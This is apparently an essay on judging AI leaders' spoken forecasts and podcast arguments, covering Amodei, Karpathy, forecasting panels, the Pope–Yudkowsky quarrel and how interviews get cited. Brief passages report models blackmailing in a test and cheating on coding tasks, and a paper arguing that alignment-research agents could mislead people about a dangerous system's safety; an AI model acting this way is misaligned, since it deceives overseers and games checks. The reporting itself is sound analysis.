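Amodei made his most disputed forecast on 10 March 2025, when Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked him on stage how AI would affect jobs. According to the Council's official transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said of a world where AI writes 90 per cent of the code, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

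The words, date and deadlines of Amodei's forecast are all clear, but he didn't say whose code he meant or what counts as code. People have since judged the forecast by quite different standards.

The Information, a technology news site, took the 90 per cent forecast to cover all code everywhere. After the six months were up, it asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for a verdict, and Claude gave Anthropic's chief executive an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 per cent of all code and 20 to 25 per cent of the code that goes into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence for the exact shares, but the true figure was surely far below 90 per cent.

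Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, chose the more charitable reading that Amodei was talking about Anthropic. In Redwood's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, published seven months after the forecast, he drew on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff. He estimated that AI wrote about 50 per cent of the code that employees merged into shared projects, and close to 90 per cent on a minority of teams. He thought the share was probably closer to 90 per cent than to 50 if it included code that was useful only briefly, such as a script run once.

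Amodei gave no probability either, so Greenblatt inferred one. Somebody who says "three to six months" presumably thinks the event has an even chance of happening within four and a half months, which makes it about 65 per cent likely within six. A listener could also take "I think we'll be there" to mean more like 90 per cent. The table shows the forecast's score at six months under both readings, on the generous assumption that the share had reached 90 per cent when scripts are included.

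| What counts as code at Anthropic | Outcome | Score at 65% | Score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged into shared projects | No | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| All useful code, including scripts run once | Yes | 0.12 | 0.01 |

If Amodei's forecast is assigned a probability of 65 per cent, its score is better than the 0.25 for a 50 per cent forecast on the second reading, but worse on the first. At a probability of 90 per cent, its score is nearly perfect on the second reading and very poor on the first. The worldwide reading gives the same scores as the first reading, even though the actual share was much further from 90 per cent, because the Brier score doesn't measure how close a failed forecast came to being right.

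Greenblatt had expected the forecast to fail, and estimated that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei. This uses another scoring rule, which compares the probabilities that two people gave to what actually happened. One bit means that the winner's probability was twice the loser's. Amodei's implied chance of a "no" at six months was 35 per cent, so Greenblatt would have needed to give "no" a little over 70 per cent to win that much on that question. But he was describing the forecast he thinks he would have made, and neither that nor Amodei's "may" can be scored.

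Amodei has given several accounts of how his forecast turned out. Greenblatt quotes him as saying in September 2025 that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Journalists reported the claim without the qualification. In early 2026 he told Patel that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He called it a very weak criterion and said people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90 per cent fewer engineers. He also said he had made the forecast eight or nine months earlier, but it was nearer eleven. His dating would move the six-month deadline two or three months later, closer to when the claim became true.

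Greenblatt expected AI to reach 90 per cent of merged code at Anthropic between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after Amodei's forecast. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that by January Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months. One engineer's experience doesn't give a company-wide figure, but by late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei was therefore right about the direction and, on the stricter reading, at least a few months too early. His twelve-month forecast can't be scored because he said only that it "may" happen, though Greenblatt notes that people often quote it as if he had said it would.

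### Forecasts with numbers attached

Amodei has also given forecasts with probabilities, mostly about what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". By this he means AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in many fields and can do anything a person can do on a computer. At the Council on Foreign Relations he said he was 70 or 80 per cent confident it would arrive in two, three or "maybe four" years. Eleven months later he told Patel it was "more like a 50/50 thing" within one to two years, or maybe one to three.

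Both ranges end in early 2029, so his probability for nearly the same deadline seems to have dropped by at least 20 points. He may have become less confident, but the apparent change could easily come from the phrasing. He told Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, and a speaker who adds "maybe four" or "maybe three" to a range hasn't said how much probability he assigns to the extra year.

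In a single interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei gave different probabilities that a "country of geniuses" in a data centre would arrive within ten years. He first said 90 per cent, and half an hour later said "99%, 95%". If it fails to arrive by 2036, these forecasts will get Brier scores of 0.81, 0.98 and 0.90, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. As a way to decide the outcome, he suggested that everyone in Washington would know if it had arrived.

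### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, gave what may be the best-known timeline of 2025. Patel titled their October interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Patel opened by asking why Karpathy had called this the decade of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, when others in the industry were calling it the year of agents. Karpathy said to think of an agent as an employee or an intern. He said current agents couldn't do that work, and that fixing what they lacked would take "about a decade".

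More than an hour later in the interview, Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human. He calls it a major concession to leave out physical work, as most people now do. A good intern falls well short of this definition. Willison (2025), a programmer who linked to the interview on his blog the next day, noticed that he and Karpathy also meant different things by "agent".

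The press made Karpathy's forecast sound more pessimistic than it was. In *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune that Karpathy thought AGI was "at least a decade away", which turns his central guess into a minimum. She quotes a chief executive who wrote that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would.

Karpathy answered on X that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". He accepted that his forecast was about AGI but objected to its being read as gloomy. In his summary of the interview, he called his timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than what one hears at an AI house party in San Francisco or in his readers' Twitter feeds, but "still quite optimistic" next to the growing number of AI deniers and sceptics. Roytburg's article includes only the first of these comparisons. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh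 Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, calculated that the people at those parties must expect AGI in one or two years. He also quotes the podcaster John Coogan, who noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days" (three thousand days is a little over eight years). People took Altman's forecast as bold, but a similar number from Karpathy a year later sounded like a retreat.

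Karpathy's view of agents soon changed. By January 2026 he was programming mostly by instructing agents in English, and he thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*). Soon afterwards he said that agents had barely worked before December and had become reliable since (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*). Wiblin gives him as the first example of an expert whose opinion swung within months, saying that Karpathy had called agents "slop" in October and completely reversed his view two months later (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, 2026).

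The reversal is a bit smaller than it sounds. In the October interview, Karpathy had also called the early agents "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily. His winter comments were about programming and didn't include a new date for AGI, so it's unclear whether "a decade" is still his view. That forecast runs until about October 2035, and he didn't give a probability for it.

Karpathy's and Amodei's forecasts can be compared by giving each as a probability for the same year. If Karpathy's "about a decade" means even odds by then, he gives about 50 per cent by early 2036, while Amodei gives 90 per cent for something similar. They disagree far more about 2028. Amodei thinks there is a roughly even chance by then, and Karpathy presumably thinks it very unlikely. Comparing "one to three years" with "a decade" obscures the fact that both men expect the technology to arrive in time to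 affect most of their listeners' careers.

### What a fixed procedure adds

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, avoids many of these problems by asking everyone the same question in writing. In April and May 2026 it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

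These dates are more than a decade later than Karpathy's, but they are also for a much more capable AI. An AI that beat nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer but lost to the best tenth of architects would fail the institute's test, even though it would be far more capable than Karpathy's intern.

The panel's answers also assumed that AI will reach this level this century. Suppose an expert whose answer is 2050 gives a 10 per cent chance that AI won't reach it this century. Her even odds for 2050 apply only to the other 90 per cent, so her overall chance of seeing it by 2050 is 45 per cent. A newspaper that reports "experts expect it by 2050" leaves out that condition, just as the notes to Christiano's interview left out the Dyson sphere.

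The wording of a fixed question affects dates as much as it affects estimates of extinction risk. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when every occupation could be fully automated. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The two dates should have been close, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

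The best evidence on whether structured elicitation makes forecasts more accurate comes from politics. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, analysed four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Participants gave probabilities for events with clear deadlines and received Brier scores. Some were randomly assigned to a training module of less than an hour, on habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. They scored 6 to 11 per cent better than the untrained, a real but modest gain. Both groups answered precise questions in writing, so the result can't show how much better either would have done than guests on a podcast. Most of the questions also concerned the next few months rather than dates as distant as the 2040s.

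Structured forecasting has a poor record on AI so far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts could exchange arguments and revise their answers over several months. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The median superforecaster had given it a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by then, and the median expert 8.6 per cent, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. The procedure made the error easy to measure but didn't prevent it. Someone who had casually said "maybe one in five" on a podcast would have received a better score of 0.64.

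Amodei's general expectation of fast progress has held up better than those answers. People remember the guests who turned out to be right, so his case is not enough to conclude that interviews produce better forecasts. A fair comparison would need every dated forecast from every guest, including the ones too vague to score.

### The reasons behind a date

Defenders of interviews can reply that a date is often the least useful part of a forecast. Readers can't tell from a median of 2050 whether the panel doubts that AI will be clever enough or expects businesses to be slow to use it. Patel's guests had to explain their reasoning. Christiano, for example, split his uncertainty about the next few years into "two factors of a half". The first was his chance that a much larger model would be smart enough to do human jobs. The second was his chance that it could start without much of what he called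 "schlep", such as collecting special training data and rearranging how people work. Their product is 25 per cent. A reader who thinks companies will adopt such models quickly can raise the second number and get a different forecast.

Amodei also explained where his 90 per cent came from. He allowed about 5 per cent for disasters such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories, and another 5 per cent for the possibility that AI never fully masters work that is hard to check, like writing a novel or making a fundamental discovery. If AI does well at such work over the next few years, listeners will know that the second 5 per cent should shrink, whether or not they trust Amodei.

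The reasons behind a forecast matter more if people disagree about something other than the technology. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society rest largely on assumptions about history, including which time frame is appropriate and whether technological progress tends to accelerate. Karpathy's answer supports them. When Patel asked why he expected a decade and not one year or fifty, Karpathy said he had spent about 15 years watching people in AI make predictions and seeing how they turned out. One of the failures was his own work at OpenAI on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, years before language models were good enough to make it work. A survey would have recorded his forecast as 2035, without showing that it was mainly a correction for that kind of optimism.

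People interviewed about their forecasts do not always derive their numbers from the reasons they give. Karpathy said that a decade was what it "feels like" when he averages things out. Christiano found a 20-point gap between his reasons and his figure, but only because Patel asked him to reconcile them. Panels can also ask for written reasons, as the institute did in its 2022 tournament, but a participant who writes down 40 per cent may never be asked why it isn't 60.

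Greenblatt wants the heads of AI companies to keep making public forecasts, but about the next three to twelve months and with a clear way to decide the outcome. They could forecast, for example, which software tasks AI will be able to complete by itself. He worried that criticism like his would teach them to avoid specifics, and promised to praise any who tried. A podcast host could help by asking, before changing the topic, what they would both have to see in a year to agree that the guest had been wrong.

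## Whether a talk for lay listeners should be answered like a written argument

A critic of an interview can answer either what the speaker said in it or the fuller case the speaker has made in writing. In March 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope answered a recording of Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky replied that the recording was the wrong thing to answer.

### What Yudkowsky told Bankless

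The show released its interview, *We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, on 20 February 2023. The hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to move from ChatGPT to cryptocurrency, but dropped the rest of their agenda because nothing on it seemed to matter any more. Adams warned listeners not to continue unless they were ready for an existential crisis. He said he wanted to refute some of what he had heard but didn't know enough to fully disagree with any of it. The hosts therefore asked Yudkowsky nothing like the questions Filan put to Christiano.

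His central claim was that nobody knows how to control in detail what a powerful AI ends up wanting. He defined a superintelligence as something that beats all of humanity at every mental task, and he expected it to want something unrelated to people and to use their atoms for it.

Yudkowsky's main evidence was evolution. For millions of generations, natural selection favoured only the spread of an animal's genes. Yet it produced humans who had no idea what a gene was and who now use condoms. They also love ice cream, which combines more sugar, salt and fat than any food their ancestors could find. Yudkowsky thought that gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors, would probably do even worse at producing the goals its designers wanted.

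Towards the end, Adams asked Yudkowsky what he hoped listeners would take away. Yudkowsky had no concrete hopes. He was on a sabbatical, which gave him time for podcasts, and he mostly expected the appearance to do more harm than good. But he thought he might as well "say what I think and see what happens".

### Pope's reply and the quarrel about it

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope quoted the interview passage by passage, in order, and objected to each passage. He described himself as an "alignment insider" and put the chance of doom at around 5 per cent. He wrote the response because he had heard people complain that optimists rarely answered the pessimists' specific arguments.

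Pope thought people could learn roughly nothing about how hard alignment is from the comparison with evolution. Evolution acts on the genome, which determines how a brain learns, and has very little direct influence on what any individual learns. Each generation starts again, so a modern person who likes ice cream is a new learner brought up in a new environment. The usual worry about AI is that a single system will learn one thing in training and then behave differently in use. Gradient descent also directly changes the network that produces the behaviour, which evolution can't do with a brain. Pope's practical lesson from ice cream was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". A commenter asked whether this just meant using the true reward function, which would assume away much of the problem. Pope had said in the post that he didn't think it was easy.

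Yudkowsky's first comment on Pope's post began "This is kinda long." He asked Pope to name his strongest point, so that he could test one part of the post if he found the time. He later wrote that he was still surprised when a critic chose to answer an "unscripted unrehearsed off-the-cuff podcast" meant to give lay listeners a first idea of the subject. He said a critic who wanted to grapple with his ideas should pick an item from "A List of Lethalities", his 2022 LessWrong post listing reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone.

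There is a good case for answering a talk for lay listeners differently from a written argument. Someone explaining an unfamiliar subject has to leave out premises and qualifications, and chooses examples because they are easy to follow. A hole that a critic finds in the short version may only be something the speaker left out. Refuting that version doesn't refute the full argument, but readers may wrongly conclude that it does. Yudkowsky had also already argued at length with informed critics, in published conversations with Christiano, Shah and others. Nobody can answer every critic, and asking for the strongest point is a quick way to decide whether a very long post deserves a day's work.

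Pope replied that he had already followed this advice. Seven months earlier, he had written a post about the argument from evolution in item 16 of the list. In all that time, it had drawn less than 5 per cent as many comments as his post about the podcast drew in a day. A commenter who seemed to help run the site answered that people enjoy finding faults in off-the-cuff remarks, and that many busy threads consist largely of misunderstandings. The number of comments is therefore weak evidence of which post was better. But a critic who wants to change people's minds needs them to read the criticism, and hardly anyone had discussed the earlier post.

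The interview had also reached far more people than an argument on a specialist forum normally would. An undated saved copy of the Bankless page on YouTube shows 294,537 views. The introduction to *Full Transcript*, on LessWrong, gives the podcast's "traction" as the reason for posting it. The early transcripts of the off-the-cuff talk contained many important errors, so Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, published a carefully checked version before Pope replied.

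One of Pope's defenders asked how listeners could have found the written argument when the podcast didn't mention the list, LessWrong or Yudkowsky's earlier essays. This is nearly right. Nobody mentioned the list, and Adams ended by sending listeners to MIRI's website. But Adams had praised LessWrong when he introduced Yudkowsky, who told listeners to look up his written reply to the AI researcher François Chollet. Pope had read the list and commented on it, so these omissions don't excuse him, though they do give him a reason to answer the version that most people had heard.

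Another commenter distinguished between developing theories about AI and discussing it publicly. Yudkowsky was doing the latter on Bankless, and so was Pope when he answered. The commenter said Pope was really arguing against the "Eliezer Yudkowsky Homunculus" in listeners' heads. If so, the real Yudkowsky didn't need to reply, and the commenter thought silence would have been wiser than complaining about the length of Pope's response.

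### Whether current AI improves itself

When Yudkowsky asked Pope for his strongest point, Pope chose his section on self-improvement, where he was "pretty sure you're just wrong". He added that he would be most interested in a response on evolution.

The disputed remark came after Adams asked why the catastrophe would happen so suddenly. Yudkowsky answered with the example of the board game Go. DeepMind's programs had gone from competing with professionals to beating the world champion within a couple of years, and the company then built AlphaGo Zero, which learned without studying any human games. Yudkowsky said all this had happened without a system "that improves itself, or even that gets smarter as you run it", as people do over their lifetimes. He was implying that a system that could do this could advance even faster.

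Pope took him to mean that AI systems don't get better at learning while developers train them. "This is wrong," he wrote, because language models get better at learning during training as well as becoming more capable. He cited an experiment in which models with more previous training drew broader lessons from the same new data, while models with less relied on memorisation and shallow rules of thumb.

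Yudkowsky replied that Pope had "straightforwardly completely misunderstood" him. He had meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time somebody runs it. Developers normally train a model, fix its internal numbers and then run copies of it to answer users, a stage known as inference. A person who spends a day on a hard problem may become permanently better at such problems, but a model with fixed numbers doesn't.

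The transcript mostly supports Yudkowsky. The passage was about programs that play Go, and he can't have meant GPT-4 in particular, because OpenAI hadn't released it and he had mentioned it only as a rumour. But his reading of "as you run it" fits the words much better than Pope's does. Earlier in the interview he had said of ChatGPT, "It doesn't get smarter every time you run it." Pope apparently didn't connect the two remarks, which is an easy mistake to make when answering a conversation one passage at a time.

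Pope admitted that this meaning hadn't occurred to him, because he thought of a lifetime's learning and a single run of a finished model as completely different things. He added Yudkowsky's correction to his post. He also found the same idea in a written exchange between Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander, which he had read before writing the post. In that exchange, Yudkowsky described human brains as doing "runtime learning".

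Pope still thought Yudkowsky was wrong. AlphaGo Zero played a batch of games, checked which ones it had won, and adjusted its weights. DeepMind could have updated the weights after every move if it had also trained a program to judge how good each move was. Similarly, OpenAI could keep training GPT-4 during a conversation, though this would cost more and let malicious users feed it bad data. Researchers had already built systems that learn continuously, and these didn't need massively less data than ordinary ones. Pope accepted that AI was worse than people at continuous learning, but he expected it to catch up through steady progress and didn't think a single discovery would unlock a sudden jump in ability.

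Yudkowsky could fairly say that Pope had spent several paragraphs refuting a claim nobody had made. But Yudkowsky corrected the mistake in one sentence, and Pope's post now includes an objection to what Yudkowsky actually believes. The mistake is also weak evidence about the rest of the post. A critic who misunderstands one passage may well have misunderstood others, but Pope's case against the evolution argument doesn't depend on anything he wrote about self-improvement, and Yudkowsky's reply didn't mention evolution.

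Pope noticed another ambiguity only when he read his own transcript. Yudkowsky had said that a good outcome would require him to be wrong about something in a way that made the problem easier, and mentioned "those people who don't think that alignment's going to be all that hard". He then compared the situation to building a first rocket, where it would be surprising if a mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel.

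Pope couldn't tell whose mistakes Yudkowsky meant, so he had to answer both readings. If Yudkowsky meant the optimists' mistakes, Pope had little objection, since people who expect success should usually become less confident when they find an error. If Yudkowsky meant his own, Pope was baffled. He saw Yudkowsky as an onlooker explaining why a rocket would fail, and a mistake in the onlooker's reasons should raise the odds of a successful launch. Written arguments can be ambiguous too, but a writer has a chance to notice before publishing.

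### What a speaker has to stand behind

An unscripted remark can still be the speaker's view. Yudkowsky said he had come to say what he thought, and he kept to his conclusion however the hosts approached it. He also stated it more formally, saying that superintelligence will kill everyone before less capable AIs have killed a million people. Critics can reasonably hold him to that. An online bibliography even lists the whole episode as a work by Yudkowsky, although the hosts chose the questions and did a good deal of the talking.

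Yudkowsky was less committed to other remarks. Before suggesting what an AI trained to predict humans might come to like, he called the idea a "very unreliable wild guess", and Pope quoted those words before arguing against it. (Pope later added that he had overclaimed a bit in that argument.) Yudkowsky also described an AI that emails instructions to laboratories and eventually makes tiny bacteria that kill everyone at the same moment. He offered this as a plan that an AI as clever as himself could devise, and said a cleverer one might do better. Someone who showed that the bacteria are impossible would refute only this example, and would still have to answer the claim that a superintelligence would find some way to win.

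The best way to tell whether a spoken argument is only a simplification is to compare it with the written one. In item 16 of the list, Yudkowsky writes that humans don't explicitly pursue genetic fitness, even though evolution selected for nothing else. He says this is the only known case, but that there are "deep theoretical reasons" to expect the same result again. In the interview he made the same argument at greater length, using condoms and ice cream as examples. Pope's objection applies equally to both versions, so Yudkowsky can't dismiss it by pointing out that he was talking to beginners. His complaint is fair on self-improvement, where his written exchange with Alexander was clearer than the interview.

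A large audience doesn't oblige a speaker to answer every critic. One commenter pointed out that declining to answer some long critiques is very different from refusing to engage with any. Others thought Yudkowsky owed more than an ordinary author, because he wanted governments to act on his conclusions in ways that could increase the risk of war. In the interview he had wondered how the world could ever reach a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster of AI chips.

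He had also told listeners that the wider scientific field hadn't done "anything like an impressive job of arguing against" his view. Saying this to a large audience invites critics to reply where that audience might hear them, so it shouldn't be surprising when one does. To his credit, he also recommended people who disagreed with him. He named Christiano, whom Bankless later interviewed, as the one opponent with a coherent technical view.

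A speaker can get most of the benefit of a full reply by saying which remarks he stands by, which were imprecise, and where the better version is. Yudkowsky did this in one sentence for his remarks on self-improvement, and Christiano did it in a short post for the figures from his own Bankless interview. A speaker who does this can leave the rest of a long critique unread without disowning what he said. Yudkowsky's interview included an appeal to look at his own institute, and it is harder to defend accepting an interview's influence while treating its arguments as not worth criticizing.

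### The search for a canonical text

Yudkowsky's advice to answer the written argument assumes that critics can tell which text to answer. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They have a stake in the dispute, since their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They settled on Yudkowsky as the community's central figure and on his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the closest thing to a canonical statement of its case. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's thesis is that the major AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that succeeding would end life on Earth.

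Barnett and colleagues found the book little more precise than a podcast. In the chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals, they counted roughly 800 words of dialogue between two imaginary aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI company. The closest thing they found to an empirical argument was in the online appendix, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour by real models, such as blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks. "A List of Lethalities", which a critic could answer instead, is even less like a finished treatise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely shares Yudkowsky's worries, welcomed it in *On AGI Ruin* as "the definitive list of Eliezer Rants".

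Their main theoretical objection is also Pope's. They argue that natural selection can act only on genes, while gradient descent controls every number in a network and so should produce a much closer match between what developers train for and what they get. Yudkowsky and Soares had as much time as they wanted to prepare the evolution argument for their book, and critics answered it in nearly the same way as they had answered the podcast. This suggests that Pope's objection to the argument did not depend on a careless phrase in an interview, though it doesn't prove the objection right. Commenters on the essay replied that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, in which case its absence from today's models would prove little.

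The complaint about a missing text is only partly justified, because alignment researchers don't agree on enough for one text to represent them all. Shah thinks an AI takeover probably won't happen, and Christiano's estimate of 22 per cent in 2023 was far below Yudkowsky's near certainty. Refuting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would answer its two authors but hardly weaken the case for worrying about a one in five or one in ten chance.

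When a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter agreed that there was no standard text but said critics could read several and answer the best form of the argument, as academics routinely do. Another asked which version that was, and how it differed from the one in the book. A third participant hadn't read the book but, based on podcasts with Yudkowsky and Soares, wanted them to focus more on empirical evidence.

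## How interviews get into papers, textbooks, books and datasets

Pope quoted the Bankless interview passage by passage, so his readers could compare each objection with Yudkowsky's words. Most authors take one sentence or one number from an interview, and readers have to rely on the citation. The citation can give a speaker, a show and a web address, or just the word "interviews" and a year.

Alignment researchers can hardly avoid citing spoken sources. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, observed that people in the field also share new ideas through talks and instant messages, because these are faster than papers. Their reference list begins with a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky on "the AI alignment problem". The field may owe its name partly to that talk. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, trace the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, and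 the first early use they list is a work by Yudkowsky from that year, presumably the same talk.

### A direct citation, checked

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, cite Patel's February 2026 interview with Amodei in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Their paper is about a leading proposal for making very powerful AI safe, having AI agents take over more and more of the alignment research. They argue that the agents could convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe without meaning to deceive anyone, because much of the research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear test of success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. One example is deciding how much a laboratory result reveals about how an AI will behave once people rely on it.

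Bowkis and colleagues write that people sometimes reply to this worry by suggesting that more reinforcement learning (RL) on a widening range of tasks, mostly ones with results that are easy to check, will also make models better at fuzzy work. In RL, a model attempts a task and training rewards it for good results. Bowkis and colleagues cite "Amodei and Patel, 2026" for this suggestion.

The reference list entry gives the episode's title, the show, the month and a web address, but no timestamp. Readers therefore have to search a long episode, whose last chapter begins at an hour and 47 minutes. The passages that support the sentence are in the first half-hour, in two chapters of the transcript (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Dario Amodei*).

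In the first, Amodei compares RL with the early history of language models. As he remembers it, OpenAI trained GPT-1 on fan fiction, and getting better at fan fiction didn't make it much better at other kinds of text. OpenAI then trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of the internet, and models began to do tasks they hadn't been trained on, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices. He thinks RL is following the same path, from maths contests to code to many other tasks, and that "then we're going to increasingly get generalization".

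The second passage is in a chapter called "Is diffusion cope?", where few readers would think to look for it. Patel objects that Amodei's emphasis on tasks with checkable results suggests he doubts that models generalise. Amodei denies it: "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't."

The citation is therefore sound, though Amodei was slightly less definite than the paper's wording. He was "almost sure", and he described a possible future in which models master everything that can be checked and only part of the rest. His examples of tasks that are hard to verify are planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel, whereas Bowkis and colleagues count writing among the fuzzy tasks that people can judge reliably. In these passages Amodei doesn't mention judging whether an AI is safe, which is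 the paper's main concern. His claim is broad enough to cover it, but Bowkis and colleagues made that connection themselves.

The reference is also misleading because it lists Amodei and Patel as if they were joint authors, when Patel was arguing against the suggestion. He asked why companies build so many separate RL tasks, including ones that teach a model to use a single office program, if models can learn in a general way. The two people in an interview often disagree, but a reader who sees only "Amodei and Patel" would assume that they agreed, because co-authors all stand behind what their paper claims.

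Bowkis and colleagues then reject the suggestion. They think models write well because developers trained them on similar tasks, using feedback from people or the models' own critiques, so good writing is no evidence that models will do well where human feedback is unreliable. They don't mention Amodei's main reason, the comparison with GPT-2, which a reader can find only by following the citation.

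The episode's page also lists its sponsors, starting with Labelbox, which sells RL tasks to AI developers. Patel asked whether such tasks make sense, which was unlikely to help Labelbox. But readers of a paper expect to learn who paid for the work it rests on, and a standard podcast reference has no place for sponsors.

### Citations that pass through someone else

People who don't have two hours for an interview can read a summary, and the Amodei episode has a long one on LessWrong, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. When it reaches Patel's question about why companies build so many RL tasks, the next line is "Because the RL and giving it more data clearly works?" This seems to be the blogger's own answer. Amodei had said that the aim was to train on enough different things for the model to generalise, as had happened with ordinary text. Anyone who cited the summary at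 that point would give Amodei the wrong reason and miss the idea that Bowkis and colleagues were citing him for. (The summary also turns his "country of geniuses" into a "country of genuines".)

Textbooks often quote spoken remarks from the press. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of AI risks, is a chapter of the AI Safety Atlas, a free textbook from the French Center for AI Safety. Its section on deception opens with a paragraph from Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, that begins "These things are alien." The chapter names Leahy and cites Time magazine, 2023, so a student can look for the article, but it doesn't include the reporter's question or show whether Leahy went on to qualify the comparison.

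Elsewhere in the chapter, Grey and Segerie note that people disagree about how to divide attention between present harms and extreme risks. They cite two public debates, one at the Oxford Union and one in the Munk series, by event and year. The debates are reasonable evidence that a disagreement exists, since a debate has opposing sides by design, but the citations name no speakers, so a student can't tell from them who argued what.

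Authors usually get interview figures from lists. Wikipedia and PauseAI, for example, each keep a page of risk estimates from well-known people. The Independent reported the "50 per cent" Christiano gave on Bankless, and an editor added the newspaper's figure to Wikipedia's table. A textbook's author would then copy it from there, and neither the editor nor the author would need to listen to the recording.

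An author who cites the list is at least honest about where the number came from, and a careful reader can trace it back. Copying the list's reference to the podcast without listening to the episode is worse, because the citation looks first-hand and readers have no reason to suspect that a newspaper chose which of Christiano's two figures to print.

### "Interviews (2025)"

Some authors quote people without giving a source. Korinek (2024) wrote *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* for a conference held by the Peterson Institute for International Economics and the International Monetary Fund. To show that expected dates for AGI have moved closer, he quotes Sam Altman as saying in early 2024 that "AGI will be a reality in 5 years, give or take". He gives no reference for this quotation, although he gives one for the Hinton quotation just before it.

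A reader can still find the source by searching for Altman's exact words. But the paper doesn't show whether he said or wrote them, what he meant by AGI, or what came after "give or take". What came after could matter a good deal, because people often put their doubts at the end of a sentence.

Korinek draws on these forecasts when he assumes, for the rest of the paper, that AGI will arrive within the foreseeable future, "in line with Hinton's prediction". Hinton had said 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence". Korinek says openly that he is setting the uncertainty aside for clarity, and he thinks the economic problems he describes would point in the same direction even without full AGI. Still, a reader who starts from his conclusions could easily forget how unsure Hinton was.

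*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) gives even less detail about its sources in a table of seven AGI predictions. Only one row, for the scenario *AI 2027*, names a publication. Other rows have entries such as "Public statements (2025)", "Various statements (2025)" and "X posts (2025)". Amodei's prediction (2026–2027) and LeCun's (2040 to 2050 or later) are both attributed to "Interviews (2025)".

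Readers can partly check Amodei's entry against the forecast he gave at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, which covered March 2027 to March 2029. That period overlaps with the table's range only in the last ten months of 2027, and the forecast rules out earlier dates only by implication. He may well have given earlier dates in another interview that year, but the table doesn't cite one, so a reader who finds a mismatch can't tell whether the entry is a mistake or comes from a different interview.

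The table also omits Amodei's probability and changes the event he was forecasting. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane define AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task a human can, but Amodei's forecast was for his "country of geniuses", a more demanding standard than matching an ordinary person. A notes column calls his forecast a "conservative timeline", although it is the earliest in the table.

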